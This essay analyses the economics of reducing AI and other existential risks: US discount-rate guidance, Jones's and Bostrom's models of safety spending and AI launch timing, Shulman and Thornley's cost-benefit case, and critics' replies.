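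The US government's guidance on discount rates has changed twice. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the White House told agencies in its 2003 Circular A-4 to use both 3% and 7%, and a 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2% for most of this century. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation is therefore official guidance again.

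Agencies have also become less consistent about putting a price on lives. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would stop putting a dollar value on lives saved when it sets limits on ozone and fine particles. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, and its head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told reporters that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented" (Planet Detroit). He added that these air rules account for most of the deaths that recent EPA regulations prevent.

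Other agencies continue as before. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted a VSL for children twice the adult figure, but returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). Still, the EPA's decision is a bad precedent for Shulman and Thornley. Researchers can count deaths in places with more and less air pollution, but they can't do anything similar for an AI catastrophe. Officials who find the pollution estimates too uncertain are therefore unlikely to accept estimates of AI risk.

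The rules that Shulman and Thornley cite also don't cover most of the policy they want. For decades, presidents have ordered agencies to run cost-benefit analyses on major regulations, and courts have struck down regulations that ignored the results. But most of the $400 billion is public spending, which Congress has to approve, and Congress has no duty to fund a programme just because it passes a cost-benefit analysis.

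### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered AI by itself in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large as that from Covid-19. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

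In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for one period. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of the life that remains and *β* is a discount because it comes later. At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

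*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending and *v* is the value of the remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious round numbers: 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*. They multiply to 1.8%, so spending would be a little under 2% of GDP.

Jones's full baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If one future generation the size of today's also counts, the share rises to 29.5%. Jones then ran the version without future generations 10 million times, with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at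 least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's results seem to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 years' GDP. This spending would remove two-thirds of that risk, which is worth 0.4 years' GDP, so people would pay about four times what they gain. The equations appear to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income. With the same unit for both, the baseline supports no spending. This check uses the March 2025 draft. Jones has since published the paper as a book chapter, and still concludes in the abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

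Even with the correction, Jones's approach doesn't show that AI safety is a poor investment. The spending fails the test under his baseline because he assumes that money reduces risk very little. If spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, removes only 0.25 percentage points of risk, the first $10 billion removes about 0.0001 percentage points, a twelfth of what Shulman and Thornley's cautious test requires. They guess that their full package would reduce risk about 20 times as much per dollar. Whether the spending passes depends on which figure is used, and neither is based on evidence about safety work.

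Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger from AI, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, suggests. But this is the value of removing the risk completely, whether or not anyone knows how. Their model also has an infinite time horizon, so the result is not an argument from the interests of people alive today.

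### How much a longtermist policy would add

Shulman and Thornley's second claim is that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. They argue, first, that both governments would adopt many of the same measures, since work on AI safety and pandemics ranks highly whether we count the lives it saves soon or the future it protects. Second, they argue that further spending achieves less and less, partly because measures undermine each other.

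Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever came second would reduce it by only 0.25. A longtermist government would be paying for the third, fourth and fifth measures, after cost-benefit analysis had already justified funding the best ones.

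The argument is reasonable, but Shulman and Thornley do not put a number on "almost", and they note that their diagram comparing the measures is not to scale. Ord's point about marginal spending also matters, because if cost-benefit analysis funds a much smaller package than they expect, longtermism has more to add. They also put worldwide spending on AI risk at under $100 million a year. That figure is now far too low, so some of the easy gains they expected may already have been made.

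Nuclear war is a partial exception to the overlap. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war this century at 5% but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. A government that counts present lives would therefore give nuclear work more weight than a strong longtermist would, and longtermists might move some nuclear funding to AI and pandemics.

### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

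The largest difference concerns refuges, which are bunkers where a small group could survive a catastrophe. For people alive today, a disaster that spares only a few thousand people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Longtermists consider extinction far worse, because survivors could have descendants and eventually restore civilisation.

Refuges have little value in a CBA. A refuge that would keep 1,000 Americans alive through a catastrophe with a 1.85% chance of happening this decade saves 18.5 lives in expectation, worth about $130 million at the $7 million VSL, before any discounting. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good", meaning they do little for present people but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Some other plans for surviving a disaster would do more for present people. One reader of the 2023 version estimated that storing five years of food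 for all Americans might cost $1 trillion, but that preparing to produce emergency foods quickly would cost only hundreds of millions of dollars and would pass a CBA.

Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include it. One precedent is the Justice Department's assessment of rules on access to buildings, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges.

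People might come to value such things more. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But the researchers asked respondents for a moral judgement, not whether they would pay $5 to act on it.

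### The commitment, and Ord's reply

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more on it than citizens are willing to pay. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that people may otherwise refuse to work with longtermists, for fear of what they would do with power. They compare this to Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if he believes the traveller will pay on arrival, so a traveller who cannot make a credible promise is left behind.

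Ord thought this argument was aimed at a position nobody holds. He said that valuing future people equally doesn't require present people to make unlimited sacrifices, just as valuing foreigners equally doesn't, and that longtermists can take political feasibility into account. He also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He argued that we elect leaders partly to see moral questions before the public does, as some did over slavery, so appealing to them on behalf of future generations isn't undemocratic. And he suspected that talk of costs and benefits would bore many voters and repel others.

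Thornley accepted much of this. He had no objection to longtermist arguments in public debate, and said the limit applied to the policies longtermists push for, whatever reasons they give. He still thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to impose heavy costs far beyond what its citizens would willingly pay.

Ord's long-term target was for the world to spend perhaps 1% of its income on existential risk. By comparison, $400 billion over ten years is about 0.14% of US GDP a year. Thornley liked the target, but said that a government can't use moral arguments like Ord's to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. Cost-benefit analysis puts the figure at about 0.00015 percentage points on the cautious assumptions, but officials would still need to estimate whether a particular programme can achieve it.

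## When present people's interests favour building advanced AI sooner, 2024 to 2026

Delaying advanced AI may make it safer, but people will die during the delay whom AI might have saved. A system capable of killing everyone could probably also cure many of the diseases that will otherwise kill most of us. The risk from an asteroid heading for Earth involves no such tradeoff, because deflecting it would cost people alive today only money. MacAskill warned in 2022 that concern about deaths during a delay could turn supporters of AI safety into accelerationists, and several writers have since worked out the argument in detail.

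### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction society should accept for the benefits of AI. In his main model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance at the start that everyone dies. Society should go ahead if that chance is below some cutoff.

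The cutoff depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's well-being, the cutoff is 35%. On the assumptions Jones prefers, there is a ceiling on how much consumption can improve well-being, and the cutoff is only 2% to 5%. Even with infinite consumption, the cutoff would be no more than about 7%. It stays low because people who are already comfortable would gain little from consuming more, but would be risking their lives.

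If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to between 26% and 29%, because lower mortality is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as existential risk. Most of the cutoff comes from the longer lives alone. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a person with a 1% yearly chance of dying has the equivalent of 50 years ahead, and a person with a 0.5% chance has 67. Risking 50 years for 67 is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing is below 25%, even if AI brings no extra consumption.

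Jones's model includes future births, but they affect the result only by offsetting the discount rate, so the same cutoffs hold for someone who ignores future people and discounts by 1%. When he gave the future much more weight, the cutoff rose above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. But this assumes that society must take the gamble now or never, and Jones acknowledged that waiting until the risk is lower might be better. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option to wait, and after he corrected an error in his code in 2025, some of his cases favoured a pause.

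### Barnett's reply to longtermists

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) makes the case for speed to effective altruists. Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He accepts that Bostrom's astronomical waste argument applies to asteroids, which could leave a dead planet. But he argues that AI systems that killed us would still exist, and could build their own civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the future would not be empty, so he weighs their deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

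This step matters only to longtermists, since presentists don't count the distant future. It also assumes that a civilisation of AIs would be about as valuable as ours. Barnett thinks that assuming otherwise without evidence is a bias towards our own species. His critics reply that AIs probably won't care about the things that make a future worth having.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He writes that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. That looks too high, because about 170,000 people die each day, or 620 million in a decade, and AI wouldn't save all of them. One year's deaths are about 0.8% of the world's population, so if we only count deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.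 Barnett's examples are far from that threshold, one on each side, and most of the disagreement is about cases closer to it.

His opposition to delay rests mainly on two factual claims: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk. He supports the second with the examples of aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer because people used them, found the problems and fixed them. One commenter replied that society finds it harder to adapt when a technology changes very fast, which is a reason for slower progress. These examples are also a poor guide to an accident that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to fix the problem.

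### Bostrom's surgery

In 2003, Bostrom wrote the classic argument for putting safety before speed, in which he mostly set aside the interests of people who already exist. He considers those interests in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky heart surgery on a patient whose disease will kill them without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

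In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *P* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the choice is between 60 years and 40, and the limit is 33%. If all 60 years are also twice as good as life now, the limit is 67%.

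These figures compare launching now with never launching. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after it, and let *P* fall at a continuous rate *s* as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer has one cost and two benefits, here given per year of waiting:

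- A person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, and so of losing (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ expected years.
- Someone who survives the wait has had one more year of ordinary life.
- The launch becomes safer by *sP*, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/*m*₁ years.

The best moment to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

*m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ = 1 + *sP*/*m*₁

which gives

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

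Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% each year, so that *s* is 0.105. The formula then gives 18.6%, and the risk takes about eight months to fall that far. The table follows this one case through Bostrom's later models, each of which keeps the changes made before it:

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years count equally | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
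| Life after the launch also twice as good | 20% | None |
| Extra years also worth less the more one has | About 18% | 1.1 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away. A better life after the launch favours a shorter one, and the last change brings back some caution. Higher starting risks also lead to longer waits. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50% (Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026)). At that level, the best wait in the first model is 9.4 years if safety still improves by 10% a year.

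The exact waits matter less than they seem to. In the first row, life expectancy is 1,120 years with an immediate launch, 1,121 with an eight-month wait, and 1,094 with a five-year wait, by which time the risk has fallen below 12%. So by giving up about 2% of their life expectancy, people could remove more than a third of the risk.

Bostrom's death rate also makes short waits look more harmful than they are. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million people die each year, when the real number is about 62 million. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With the real rate of about 0.8% a year, the formula gives a launch at 6% risk after a wait of about eleven years, or slightly less once we allow for the ageing of today's population. Even in the case where the table shows an immediate launch, the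 real rate gives a wait of over two years. This correction greatly weakens the argument for speed but doesn't eliminate it.

The case for an early launch also depends on age. Someone with a yearly death rate of 10% should accept a launch at up to 48% risk. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so in the first model they lose nothing by waiting until they are older. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore tends to favour speed.

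### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The formula assumes that safety improves at the same rate throughout. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes possible, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He models a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then several years at roughly the old rate before progress slows further. A pause soon after AGI becomes possible would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier or later.

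This leads to his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is available, then stopping for a few months or years before deploying it widely. In one scenario, where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to hurry and launch after 1.3 years. If safety tests are available, developers should wait longer when a system fails them and launch sooner when it passes. All of this depends on the burst of safety progress, which is an assumption of the model.

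The value of a pause also depends on whether anyone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause while it is still ahead, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks any lead is now a matter of months. Governments could enforce a longer pause, though this could push the work into secret military projects or turn a short moratorium into a permanent ban. A pause that comes too early could also leave people unwilling to try again. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

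### The longtermist answer

Bostrom left the longtermist version of the problem for future work, but we can build a simple one from the same parts. A longtermist doesn't mind much whether the people who reach the future are those alive today or their grandchildren. The main cost of waiting is then the chance *h* that something else wipes out humanity first. If a successful launch ends that danger, the best time to launch is when

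*P* = *h*/(*h* + *s*)

Suppose *h* is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the longtermist should launch when it reaches 0.9%, after about 29 years. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, about half of the people alive today would have died by then. The best wait for people alive today was eight months at that death rate, or about eleven years at the real one.

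The gap between the two launch dates is wider when safety improves slowly. If it improves at 1% a year, present people should launch at once in Bostrom's first model, while the longtermist should wait almost 80 years. If other causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the longtermist's wait in the main example would fall from 29 years to eight.

### Objections and replies

Critics responded quickly when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead* (2026). In the LessWrong comments, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model counts years of life and ignores what people want to do with them. He said many people want their children to have happy lives, or simply don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours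 a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. This answers Kulveit's point about families but not his point about survival, because the interests of people alive today include their desire for humanity to continue.

Even a modest desire of that kind changes the result. One reader reran the first model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% case, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and they could still expect to live 1,008 years. It isn't clear how many people would make this sacrifice. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to the survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

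The same reader was also disturbed by a footnote that lets *P* stand for the share of the population expected to die. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill nearly 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that this model covers only life expectancy, leaving out fairness and the declining value of extra years, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His paper does, however, list that limit in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that deliberately killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The reader answered that the timing model also permits launching at very high risks. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under that model is when the danger has fallen to 32%.

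A 1% chance that everyone dies seems worse to many people than the certain death of 1% of the population, because the gamble could leave nobody alive. Jones made this point about his own model and thought it might justify lower cutoffs. But if only the years lost by people alive now count, this difference is no reason to lower them.

The case for speed also depends on AI greatly extending life. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported the 1,400-year figure as a theoretical estimate, but Bostrom had told a LessWrong reader that he picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. A higher number would hardly matter, since endless life would shorten the eight-month wait only to about five months. But if success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400, the wait grows to almost eleven years, even with Bostrom's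 death rate. Readers also asked why the benefits would reach everyone and not just the rich, and whether a bad outcome might be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

Others argued that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence, or that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, might let people wait for it. Bostrom agreed that either would justify a longer delay. He wrote that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. But he never estimated how likely such progress is, which is a serious omission in a paper about what people lose by waiting.

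Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the moral starting point. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view and would not endorse it all things considered. He thought it might hold some seats in a moral parliament, as person-affecting views do in Lewis's argument. Exploring a single view is reasonable philosophy, but Habryka had a point about the presentation. The paper states flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, yet a surgery patient risks only their own life.

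### Safety work and short pauses

None of this weakens the case for spending on safety. If people have 40 years left whatever happens, one percentage point of extinction risk reduces their life expectancy by 0.4 years. If they would live another 1,400 years after surviving the launch, the same risk takes away 14 years. Anyone who wants to hurry because they expect AI to extend lives this much should therefore value safety research 35 times as highly as someone who expects no extension, provided that the research doesn't slow the launch. Discounting by 3% a year reduces the multiple to just under two, which still favours more safety work. Jones, in whose model large risks can be worth taking for the sake of longer lives, has also argued for spending heavily to reduce those risks.

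Short pauses can also serve present people's interests if they reduce risk enough. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk by ten percentage points, and in Bostrom's models some pause is usually best once AGI exists. A delay of several decades is the hardest to justify, because many people now alive would die before it ended.
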